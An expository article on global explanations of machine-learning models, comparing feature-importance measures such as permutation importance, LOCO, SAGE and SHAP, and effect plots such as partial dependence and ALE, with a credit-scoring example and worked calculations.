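# Global Explanations of Machine-Learning Models, and How Training Data and Learning Algorithms Determine Which Features They Use

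## What a global explanation is and which question it answers

A global explanation of a machine-learning model describes which properties of the input drive the model's outputs across a whole population of inputs, in what direction, and by how much. People need such explanations because these models derive their own rules from examples. The rules are spread over large numbers of internal parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces work on this problem to the expert systems of the 1970s, whose hand-written rules grew too complicated for users to follow. It dates the revival of this work to 2016, when deep learning had made models opaque again and the European Union adopted its data-protection regulation.

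### The trained model and its ingredients

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x), such as the probability that a borrower will repay. It comes out of a procedure:

f = A(D, seed)

D is the training data, a set of examples with known answers, or labels. A is the learning algorithm, the whole procedure that turns D into a model. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) likewise defines an algorithm as any procedure that takes a dataset and returns a model. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) allows the procedure to be random, so that one algorithm and one source of data yield a distribution of models.

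Training reduces a loss L(y, f(x)), which measures how far the prediction f(x) is from the true answer y. A common loss is squared error, (y − f(x))². The expected loss is the average loss over the population. Since a model can do well on its training data by memorising it, developers judge it on test data, which they hold back from training and usually pick at random from the same source. A feature is a property of the input that a model can use, either a named variable such as income or a pattern such as a texture in a photograph. Reliance, which can be measured in several ways, is the extent to which a model's outputs or accuracy change when someone alters or removes a feature's information.

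Randomness in training matters more than it may seem to. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that a model trained on random data is a random variable, and that someone who explains only one fit can mistake noise for a finding. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a starker example, in which models learned to classify strings of parentheses from 200,000 examples. Some checked that the brackets nested properly, while others checked only that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. On test strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, models using the nesting rule score 100% and those using the counting rule score 0%.

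An explanation can describe one model or what the learning algorithm tends to produce. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) defines the explanation of a learner as the expected value of the explanation over all the models the learning process generates. A bank that has deployed one model mostly needs the explanation of that model.

### Global and local explanations

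Suppose such a bank records each past borrower's yearly income, credit card limit, any bankruptcy, and whether the borrower repaid. Its trained model approves an applicant if their card limit is at least 8,000 and they have no bankruptcy on file. One applicant in a hundred has a bankruptcy.

A local explanation accounts for one decision. For a refused applicant with a limit of 12,000 and a bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the whole story. A global explanation covers everyone who might apply, and over that population the card limit settles nearly every case. (Beaudouin and colleagues define global explainability as explaining "the algorithm in its entirety", where "algorithm" means the trained model, f, and not the procedure A that produced it. The double use is common and confusing.)

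A feature can be irrelevant near every input and still matter to the model globally. For an applicant with a limit of 20,000, changing the limit by a few hundred does not affect the model's output, so the limit is locally irrelevant for that person. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) states that global irrelevance implies irrelevance near each input, but not the reverse.

People tend to forget that local explanations also need a comparison group. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives a toy credit score equal to 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings, and one customer with wages of 40 and savings of 35. Compared with the whole population, wages had the most positive effect on that customer's score. Compared with only the customers who had repaid, wages had the most negative effect. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a feature's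 contribution in a linear model as its coefficient times its distance from the comparison group's average, so the contribution of this customer's wages becomes negative once the group's average wages pass 40. Global explanations also depend on the population used to compute them, so an explanation computed on last year's borrowers may not hold for this year's applicants.

People use the label "global" loosely. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists 29 techniques as global in an online catalogue. One of them, temperature scaling, adjusts how confident a model's probabilities are but does not show which features the model uses.

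### One feature, three answers

Suppose card issuers in the bank's region set every customer's limit at a quarter of their income. A cut-off of 8,000 on the limit then selects the same people as a cut-off of 32,000 on income. Suppose also that income enables people to repay, and that raising someone's limit would not change their chance of repaying. Whether the card limit matters depends on what the person asking wants to know.

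| Feature | Does this model use it? | Could an accurate model use it? | Does repayment depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card limit | Yes, for nearly every decision | Yes, but it could also do without | No |
| Income | No | Yes, but it could also do without | Yes |

Raskutti and colleagues give an exact test of irrelevance for each of these questions. Feature j is irrelevant to a given model f if some function g of the other features alone reproduces the model's output on every possible input: f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ). By this test, income is irrelevant to the bank's model, but the limit is relevant.

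For accurate models in general, the test compares the lowest expected loss achievable with all features to the lowest achievable without feature j. If the two are equal, a model can be just as accurate without the feature. Income and the limit are each dispensable in this sense, but dropping both would make the predictions much worse. To measure how much accurate models could use a feature, rather than whether they need it, Fisher and colleagues take the range of reliance on it across all models whose loss is within a set margin of a benchmark.

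In the world, feature j is irrelevant if intervening to set it to any value leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

The answer about accurate models also depends on which models are considered. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' counterexamples, the outcome and X₂ are both equal to the square of X₁. A linear model needs X₂ because it can't fit the square using X₁ alone, whereas a more flexible model can compute the square from X₁ and doesn't need X₂.

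Raskutti and colleagues think no single definition can serve all purposes. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose a minimum requirement for all definitions: a feature should get zero importance exactly when it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features carry. They exclude features that are exact functions of others, so suppose the card limits follow income only roughly. The limit then gets zero importance, because it adds no information about repayment once income is known. That suits their purpose, which is scientific discovery with the model as a stand-in for the process that generated the data. It would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know which features the bank's model uses.

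Sometimes one answer can substitute for another. Statisticians speak of extrinsic importance, in a fitted model, and intrinsic importance, in the population. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) stresses that characterising a fixed algorithm does not measure a feature's relevance in the population. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, work out how far apart the two can be when importance means the rise in squared error once the feature is gone. Write f and f₋ for the fitted models with and without the feature, and f\* and f\*₋ for the best possible ones. Then

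fitted importance − population importance = E(f₋ − f\*₋)² − E(f − f\*)².

A poorly fitted full model makes the feature look less important than it is, and a poorly fitted reduced model makes it look more important. These errors shrink as both models approach the best possible predictor. In Zhao and Williamson's simulations, the estimates agreed most closely when the type of model suited how the data were generated.

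However accurate a model is, the features that help it predict an outcome need not cause that outcome. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of criminal records, where past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance, gives the same warning about the loss-based measures the package implements. A feature can also be a cause without improving predictions. If income affects repayment only through the balance in a borrower's account, a model that already uses the balance gains nothing from income. Raskutti and colleagues prove that association and causation agree on which features are irrelevant when the feature's values have been assigned at random, but few loan datasets are produced that way.

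Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the method does not match the question. They compared two versions of Shapley values, which use a scheme from game theory to divide a prediction among features. One version breaks the correlations between features and the other preserves them. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, then let each applicant replace up to ten top-ranked features with average values. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. They recognise that this result is nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model that ranking starts with the features whose replacement changes the output most.

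In their other, more informative experiment, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. The version that preserves correlations recovered more of the 40. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Spreading credit over the group therefore helped to find genes the lasso had dropped.

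### Shortcuts

Suppose the bank then opens branches in a region where card issuers give every new customer a limit of 10,000 to win business. The limit predicts nothing there, and the model approves everyone without a bankruptcy. The card limit is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Test data from the home region would not have exposed the shortcut, because the limit does predict the label there.

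Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for the decision rule and "shortcut feature" for the property it exploits. One of their examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

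They also built a miniature version in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or a count of white pixels. A standard fully connected network learned location. The design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. The shortcut therefore required both training images in which location predicted the shape and an architecture that could use location.

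### Where data ends and the algorithm begins

The line between those two contributions is partly a convention. The fixed dataset D counts as data, and everything else belongs to the algorithm: the type of model, regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple), augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), pre-training on another task, and the settings of the optimiser that adjusts the parameters. Shah and colleagues draw the same line and show why the algorithm matters. They trained bird classifiers on one dataset, some from scratch and some after pre-training on the image collection ImageNet. Adding a yellow patch to random images raised the average confidence in "landbird" by 12% in the models trained from scratch and lowered it by 4% in the pre-trained ones.

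Counting augmentation and pre-training as part of the algorithm is useful because it matches experiments that people can run, in which they hold A fixed and change D, or hold D fixed and change A. There are fair objections to this convention, since augmentation creates new examples and pre-training adds a second dataset. An effect of "the algorithm" in the bird experiment may well come from the contents of ImageNet.

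### Who needs the answer, and the order of work

Developers mostly want to know which features their model uses and whether any of them will fail after release. Auditors and regulators also start from the deployed model. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, treats the limited explainability of complex models as a problem for both banks and their supervisors. But auditors may need to answer different questions. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex, while counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change them. A model that isn't given the attribute can still violate parity by using features correlated with it.

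Scientists usually care about the world and use the model as an instrument for studying it, which can mislead them. Models that predict how cells respond when experimenters switch off a gene can look effective even if they have learned only the response common to all disturbed cells and nothing about the particular gene. How detailed an explanation should be also depends on its audience. Beaudouin and colleagues contrast a crash investigator, who needs a full record of a semi-autonomous car's decision process, with the driver, who needs to know that the car has not recognised a cyclist.

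The first step is therefore to choose the question. Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend the same order for the statistics, defining the quantity before estimating it and then attaching guarantees. The next step is to measure how much the model relies on a feature such as the card limit. This measure doesn't show whether a higher limit helps or hurts the applicant, so the feature's effect must be described next. Finding out why the model came to use the limit takes experiments, first with altered data and then with an altered algorithm. Finally, the explanation needs to be checked against the model's behaviour. For example, the bank could give the model invented applicants whose card limits and incomes disagree, and see which of the two the decisions follow.

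## Measuring how much a model relies on each feature

Most measures of reliance remove a feature's information and record how much worse the model then predicts. They differ in how they remove it, which matters little when features are independent. But when features are correlated, as income and card limit are, the same feature can score zero under one method and high under another.

### Shuffling, redrawing, retraining and sharing out

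The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst computes the model's average loss on test data, shuffles the values of feature j across the examples while leaving the other columns and the labels alone, and computes the loss again. The score is the rise in loss:

permutation importance of j = E[L(Y, f(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

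Here X₋ⱼ is all the features except j, and X′ⱼ is the value of feature j from another example picked at random. In the bank's case, each applicant keeps their income and bankruptcy record but gets another applicant's card limit. A single shuffle gives a noisy score, so software usually repeats the shuffle and averages the scores. The method takes little compute because it needs only the trained model's predictions.

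Conditional importance uses the same formula but draws the replacement value from the distribution of feature j given the other features, P(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ), so an applicant who earns 40,000 gets a card limit typical of that income. Generating these values requires a second model, and the score depends on how good that model is. *xplainfi* compared its conditional scores with those of a Python package on bike-rental data, and the scores differed for the year and for whether it was a working day. This is probably because both packages treated these categorical features as Gaussian.

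LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", removes the feature before training. The analyst trains the same kind of model again without feature j, giving f₋ⱼ, and compares the losses:

LOCO of j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) retrains the model without each feature in turn, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features or the learning algorithm is slow. The retrained model may also use the remaining features differently, so LOCO depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the original model.

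SAGE ("Shapley additive global importance") comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. It divides the model's total predictive gain among the features. The gain from a set of features S is

v(S) = E[L(Y, best constant guess)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]

where f_S averages the model's output over the features outside S. Marginal SAGE averages over values drawn without regard to X_S, and conditional SAGE averages over values that actually occur together with X_S. The analyst then adds the features one at a time and credits each with the gain it brings on arrival. The SAGE score is the average of this credit over all p! orders in which p features can arrive:

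SAGE of j = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without j

The scores add up to the gain from all features together. There are 2ᵖ possible sets of p features, over a million when p is 20, so in practice software samples only some of the orders in which features can be added.

### A worked example with two correlated features

Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal variables with correlation 0.9. The outcome is Y = X₁ + ε, where the noise ε has mean 0 and variance 0.5 and is independent of both features. The model is f = X₁, the best possible predictor, and the loss is squared error. With neither feature removed, the expected loss is E(Y − X₁)² = E(ε²) = 0.5.

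Given X₂, X₁ has mean 0.9X₂ and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so X₁ = 0.9X₂ + e, where e has variance 0.19 and is independent of X₂. All the scores for X₁ follow from this decomposition.

- Permutation: shuffling replaces X₁ with an independent X₁′ of variance 1. The error becomes X₁ + ε − X₁′, and its variance is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The rise is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.
- Conditional: the replacement is 0.9X₂ + e′, where e′ is a fresh draw with variance 0.19. The error is e + ε − e′, with variance 0.19 + 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.88. The rise is 0.38.
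- LOCO: the best model trained on X₂ alone predicts 0.9X₂. Its error is e + ε, with variance 0.69. The rise is 0.19.

X₂ scores 0 on all three measures. The model never uses X₂, so shuffling or redrawing its values changes no predictions, and retraining without it gives the same model, X₁.

For SAGE, the best constant guess is 0, with a loss equal to the variance of Y, 1.5. Knowing X₁ brings the loss down to 0.5, so v({1}) = 1, and adding X₂ does not help further, so v({1, 2}) = 1. The two versions differ over X₂ alone. Marginal SAGE averages X₁ over its whole distribution whatever X₂ is, so the prediction stays at 0 and v({2}) = 0. Conditional SAGE averages X₁ over the values that go with the known X₂. Its prediction is 0.9X₂ and its loss is 0.69, which gives v({2}) = 1.5 − 0.69 = 0.81. With two features there are only two orders of arrival:

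marginal SAGE of X₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

marginal SAGE of X₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

conditional SAGE of X₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.81) = 0.595

conditional SAGE of X₂ = ½(0.81 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.405

The same steps work for any correlation ρ.

| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | X₁ for any ρ | X₂ for any ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0 | 2(1 − ρ²) | 0 |
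| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 1 − ρ² | 0 |
| Marginal SAGE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.595 | 0.405 | 1 − ρ²/2 | ρ²/2 |

Conditional importance is exactly twice LOCO because redrawing a value adds two equal amounts of error, one from losing the true value and one from the random variation in the redrawn value. Averaging the model's predictions over n redrawn values divides the second amount by n, so the score falls to 0.19 × (1 + 1/n), or 0.192 for n = 100. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove the general version of this result for squared error and the best possible predictor. They use it to dispute the claim, in a textbook by Christoph Molnar, that conditional importance and LOCO have different interpretations because only LOCO involves retraining. They grant that this is a fair point about fitted models in practice, but the two measures have the same target.

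LOCO also shrinks as the correlation grows. At ρ = 0.99 it is only 0.02, though the model depends on X₁ just as much. In a demonstration in *xplainfi*, Y = 2X₁ + X₃ + noise, and an unused X₂ has correlation 0.8 with X₁. Permutation importance for a random forest was 3.7 times as high for X₁ as for X₃, but LOCO was only 1.5 times as high. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this "correlation distortion". They proposed dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot explain, which gives 0.19 / 0.19 = 1 in the worked example, the square of the model's coefficient. Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that it is always a distortion. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much the same information about its price, and LOCO's lower score suits someone who wants to know what each adds beyond the other.

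Conditional SAGE has a different difficulty with overlapping features. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE scores are the best additive approximation to v by weighted least squares, but v is far from additive here. X₁ alone is worth 1 and X₂ alone is worth 0.81, but together they are worth 1, not 1.81. Conditional SAGE splits the 0.81 overlap equally, so each feature scores 0.405 less than it is worth alone.

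### Mean absolute SHAP and impurity importance

SHAP, another very common method, divides each prediction among the features using Shapley values. Many people turn these contributions into a global score for each feature by averaging their absolute values over all examples. In the worked example, under the marginal version of SHAP, X₁'s contribution equals its value, so its score is the average of |X₁|, about 0.80, and X₂'s score is 0.

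Mean absolute SHAP doesn't use the labels. It measures how far a feature moves the model's outputs, whether or not it makes them more accurate, so it doesn't measure predictive value. If Y were pure noise unrelated to X₁, X₁ would still score 0.80 in the model f = X₁, while its permutation importance would be 0. The measure could still suit an auditor, since a feature that moves loan decisions matters even if it makes them worse. The conditional version also credits features the model never uses, such as X₂, which gets about 0.36 here, while X₁ gets about 0.50.

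Impurity importance applies only to decision trees and forests. Each split in a tree sorts the training examples into groups with more uniform outcomes, and a feature's score adds up the improvement from every split on that feature. The score takes little extra computation because training already computes these improvements. But Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that it favours features with many possible split points. A customer number with thousands of possible split points can therefore score higher than a yes-or-no feature with only one, even if the customer number is useless for prediction.

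*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes both impurity and permutation importance as heuristics that do not converge to a meaningful quantity in the population. This seems too harsh on permutation importance, which the paper's own analysis also covers. Reyero Lobo and Thirion, who wrote both papers with different colleagues, define such a quantity for it in their 2025 framework as the score that the best possible predictor would get.

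### The objection that shuffling creates impossible inputs

Hooker and colleagues mainly criticize permutation importance. (An earlier version of their paper, by Hooker and Mentch (2019), was titled *Please Stop Permuting Features*.) Shuffling one of two correlated features produces combinations that never occur. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the further examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

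In the worked example, the difference X₁ − X₂ has a standard deviation of 0.45 in real data and 1.41 after shuffling. About a third of the shuffled pairs differ by more than three times the original standard deviation, compared with fewer than 3 in 1,000 real pairs.

This does no harm for the model f = X₁, because its formula is the same everywhere. But a flexible model has no training examples in those regions, so its outputs there depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. Hooker and colleagues trained random forests on 200 points from a setup much like the worked example, with an outcome that depended only on X₁ and an X₂ that had a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The forests followed X₁ where there was data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree predicted an average of training examples from one end of the data or the other, depending on which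 feature it had split on. The forest's prediction was a mixture of the two, so it varied with X₂. Shuffling X₂ moves many points into these corners, which gives X₂ importance it doesn't have in the true relationship. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data disagreed with one another more at points farther from the data, and these fluctuations also raised importance scores.

They found the same thing in a larger simulation, with 2,000 training examples and an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features. Two features with weight 1 had a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling ranked both above three independent features that also had weight 1, and often above one with weight 1.2. This happened with forests and neural networks but not with linear models. When all ten features were independent, shuffling gave the right order for all three kinds of model. So the distortion requires both correlated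 features and a flexible model, which is a very common combination.

The choice of measure also changed how features ranked on real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high when its values were shuffled and the original model was kept, but low when a new model was trained on the shuffled data.

They recommend redrawing the feature conditionally, retraining, or ideally both. Each option needs an additional model. Retraining on shuffled data is unreliable by itself because shuffling still breaks the correlations between features. When they added useless features correlated with the real ones and tested whether these mattered, the false-positive rate was often far above the intended 5%. It stayed close to 5% when replacements were drawn from the true conditional distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that a superfluous feature's conditional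 importance score tends to zero if either the predictive model or the sampler is right.

A good reply to the objection is that a forest whose output varies with X₂ in the empty corners does use X₂, so a permutation score that reflects this describes the forest accurately. Hooker and colleagues leave room for this reply. They treat the score as an estimate of the score that the true relationship would get, and they set aside the "model audit", in which the analyst takes the fitted model as given and only wants to summarise its behaviour.

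For that purpose, their remedies can be worse than the problem. In the bank example, every card limit is exactly a quarter of income. The limit's conditional importance is zero because income determines the limit, so redrawing it returns the same number. Its LOCO score is zero because a model retrained without the limit can use income instead. Both measures are also zero for income. An auditor with only these two measures would conclude that the model relies on neither feature, even though the card limit determines nearly every decision, as shuffling shows.

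But this reply has limits, because a permutation score describes the model on a shuffled population, not the one the bank lends to. A high score could come mostly from applicants who could not exist. Hooker and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who distorted the results of SHAP and the related method LIME by changing a model's outputs only on unrealistic inputs. A dishonest developer could do the same. An auditor can reasonably start with shuffling but should check which examples produce the rise in loss. The auditor can also restrict the shuffling, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes three ways to do this. One converts the values to a Gaussian scale, replaces them with knockoffs (synthetic copies that keep the correlations between features), and converts the knockoffs back.

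### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley-based scores raise the same issue, in a dispute usually called "true to the model or true to the data," a name that comes from Chen and colleagues. Some researchers want scores to be true to the model, so that a feature the model never uses gets no credit. Marginal scores meet this condition, but computing them requires evaluating the model on impossible inputs. Others want scores to be true to the data, so that features carrying the same information share the credit. Conditional scores do this, which is why they give X₂ a score of 0.405.

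Chen and colleagues show the effect with a linear model that predicts death within five years, using data on 25,535 people from an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal Shapley values assigned no credit to body mass index, while conditional values assigned it some because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other inputs. Conditional values also assigned less credit to the features the model did use.

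There is a case for this, although it sounds like an error. If a bank removes a sensitive attribute from its model and the model uses correlated features instead, conditional scores can reveal this. Chen and colleagues concede that an ordinary analysis of correlations would reveal it too.

From their loan and gene experiments, they conclude that the right choice depends on the application, with marginal scores better for loan applicants and conditional scores better for biologists. They also found that biologists can have the learning algorithm, instead of the measure, spread credit over correlated features. The elastic net is a linear model that, unlike the lasso, tends to spread weight over such features. When they trained one on the gene data, marginal scores recovered more of the true genes than they had with the lasso. The gain was similar to that from using conditional scores, but fitting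 the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional calculations agree only when the features are independent. In the worked example, the two differ by ρ²/2 for each feature, so they agree at ρ = 0. Few real datasets have independent features, so the choice between the two calculations is hard to avoid.

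Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that comparing marginal and conditional SAGE directly "is not meaningful", because they estimate different population quantities. The scores of 0 and 0.405 for X₂ are both correct, so neither can be used to check the other. A comparison makes sense between methods with the same target, such as LOCO and half the conditional importance, because a disagreement then means that at least one estimate is inaccurate.

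They add that the names "marginal" and "conditional" are misleading. For the best possible predictor, marginal SAGE gives a feature zero exactly when it adds no predictive value beyond the other features, which is a conditional property. Conditional SAGE gives credit to any feature that is informative by itself.

They prove that permutation importance, too, is zero for the best possible predictor exactly when the feature adds nothing. This contradicts *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024), which tied permutation importance to marginal association. The theorem is sound, but a fitted model can be far from the best possible predictor. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments with forests, X₂ added nothing and still got a positive score.

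The warning about comparisons is right if someone treats the two SAGE versions as estimates of the same quantity. But computing both can be useful. If a feature scores zero on marginal SAGE and high on conditional SAGE, the model ignores that feature but uses other features that carry its information. This could help an auditor find proxies for a protected attribute.

### Matching the measure to the question

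Ewald and colleagues stress that choosing the right method for a given use still takes expert knowledge. The table shows which measures suit which questions about the bank's card limit.

| Question | Measure | Scores of X₁ and X₂ | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model use the feature? | Permutation importance, or marginal SAGE if the scores should add up | 2 and 0, or 1 and 0 | Part of the score may come from impossible inputs |
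| Could an accurate model use it? | Conditional SAGE | 0.595 and 0.405 | It also credits features that add nothing to the others |
| Could an accurate model do without it? | LOCO, or half the conditional importance | 0.19 and 0 | Two features that duplicate each other both score near zero |
| Does the outcome depend on it? | None of these; it takes an experiment or causal assumptions | – | A predictive feature need not be a cause |

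The second and third rows cover separate questions about accurate models because redundant features get opposite answers to them. Removing features in groups, such as income and card limit together, reduces the risk in the third row.

### Confidence intervals and their coverage

All these scores are estimated from limited data, so a ranking of features can be mostly noise, and readers can't tell whether it is without confidence intervals. An interval's coverage is the share of intervals, computed the same way from repeated samples, that contain the true value. For a 95% interval, it should be 95%.

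For one fixed model, the uncertainty comes mainly from the test examples. A 95% interval is the average rise in loss across those examples, plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the rises divided by the square root of the number of examples. To describe a learning algorithm, the analyst has to retrain on many random splits of the data and look at how the scores vary. The training sets overlap, so the scores are not independent, and intervals that ignore this are too narrow. Accuracy scores have the same problem. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested ordinary 95% intervals from cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn, and found that across 1,833 datasets they contained the true value about 55% of the time on average.

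*xplainfi* uses a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. The variance of the average score over m splits is normally the variance between splits times 1/m. The correction replaces 1/m with 1/m + (test size / training size), which makes the interval nearly twice as wide for 25 splits with 90% of the data in training. *xplainfi* describes the resulting coverage as better but still imperfect. Earlier studies evaluated the correction mainly for permutation importance, and using it with other measures is experimental.

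The usual formula can also fail for features with no importance. In the worked example, shuffling X₂ changes the loss by exactly zero on every test example, so the standard error is zero and the formula fails. With a fitted model, the changes are tiny instead of zero, but the normal approximation behind the formula can still fail. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that a simple t-test on permutation importance gives too many false positives, particularly under high correlation, and they know of no fully valid test for permutation importance. For LOCO, using separate data for the two models fixes the problem, but it makes the estimates so variable that far fewer real effects are detected.

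Methods based on ranks or signs avoid the normal approximation. *AICO* (2025) sorts a feature's effects on individual test examples and takes the endpoints of the confidence interval from the sorted list. The interval has exact coverage at any sample size, but for the median effect rather than the average. A feature that matters a great deal for a few people, such as a past bankruptcy, can have a median effect of zero.

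Less is known about SAGE. Its software reports ranges based on how much the scores vary between sampled orders of adding features, but *xplainfi* omits these ranges because their coverage is unclear. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) has since derived proper intervals for conditional Shapley importance. In a simulation with 500 examples and five features, coverage of its 95% intervals ranged from 86% to 100% across features and settings. All the figures below 95% were for the two features with no importance, whose coverage averaged about 91%. The paper attributes the variation to chance, because it ran only 50 repetitions per setting. Chance may explain part of it, but the simulation also used independent features, which are the easy case.

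Testing many features at once produces false positives even when each interval is sound. Among 20 useless features, about one will pass a test at the 5% level. *xplainfi* can adjust for this, but most of its adjustments change the p-values but not the intervals.

Confidence intervals for a feature's importance in the population, rather than in one model, also depend on how good the model is. The standard theory assumes that the model's excess risk, the gap between its expected loss and the lowest achievable loss, shrinks quickly enough to ignore as the data grows. Paillard and colleagues argue that large neural networks and random forests often violate this assumption, and that excess risk is then the main source of error in the importance score. More test data narrows the interval but doesn't reduce this error, so the interval can narrow around the wrong value.

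## Showing the shape of a feature's effect and summarising a model with rules

Importance scores don't show whether higher values of a feature raise or lower the model's output. The card limit's permutation score would be the same if high limits were instead associated with default and the bank's model rejected the people who had them. To see the direction and shape of a feature's effect, analysts plot the model's output against the feature's values, or they approximate the model with a short set of rules.

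### Three curves for one feature

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve covers one example. The analyst sets feature j to each value in a range, leaves the example's other features alone, and plots the model's output. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one such curve for every example. The average of these curves is partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001:

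partial dependence of j at value v = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

In the bank's case, 99 of every 100 ICE curves for the card limit jump from 0 (refuse) to 1 (approve) at 8,000. The curve of an applicant with a bankruptcy stays at 0. Partial dependence on the card limit therefore jumps from 0 to 0.99 at 8,000. Partial dependence on income is flat.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) come from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. The analyst computes them in four steps:

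1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that hold about equally many examples.
2. For each example in an interval, compute the output with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

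According to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), this works because taking differences removes the other features' own effects, and adding the differences up again recovers the effect of the feature of interest. ALE also needs only two model evaluations per example, while partial dependence needs one for every value on the grid, or 25 times as many with 50 values.

ALE and partial dependence can disagree, as they do for the model f = x₁ × x₂ and four examples in which the two features are equal: (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The table gives each example's ICE curve at three values of x₁.

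| Example's x₂ | Output at x₁ = −2 | Output at x₁ = 0 | Output at x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial dependence is flat. ALE is computed here over two intervals, from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2. The lower interval holds the examples with x₂ = −2 and x₂ = −1, whose outputs change by −4 and −2 across it, an average of −3. The upper interval holds the other two examples, whose outputs change by 2 and 4, an average of 3. The accumulated curve therefore falls from 0 to −3 and rises back to 0, forming a V.

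The same thing happens with the two normal variables of correlation 0.9 from the worked example. The slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.9x₁ among examples with a given x₁. Accumulating this slope gives an ALE curve of 0.45(x₁² − 1), while partial dependence is zero everywhere. (Apley's 2016 text gives the curve as ρ(x₁² − 1), which is twice too large.)

Which curve is better depends on what the reader wants to use it for. The model's outputs on the four real examples are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so they are higher at both ends, and the ALE curve shows this. But no example has a V-shaped ICE curve. The V joins the falling lines of the examples on the left to the rising lines of those on the right, and an applicant who used it to predict the effect of a large change in x₁ would be badly wrong. Apley calls the choice between the two curves here "largely academic", because when the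 interaction is strong, nobody should interpret the effect of x₁ without also looking at x₂.

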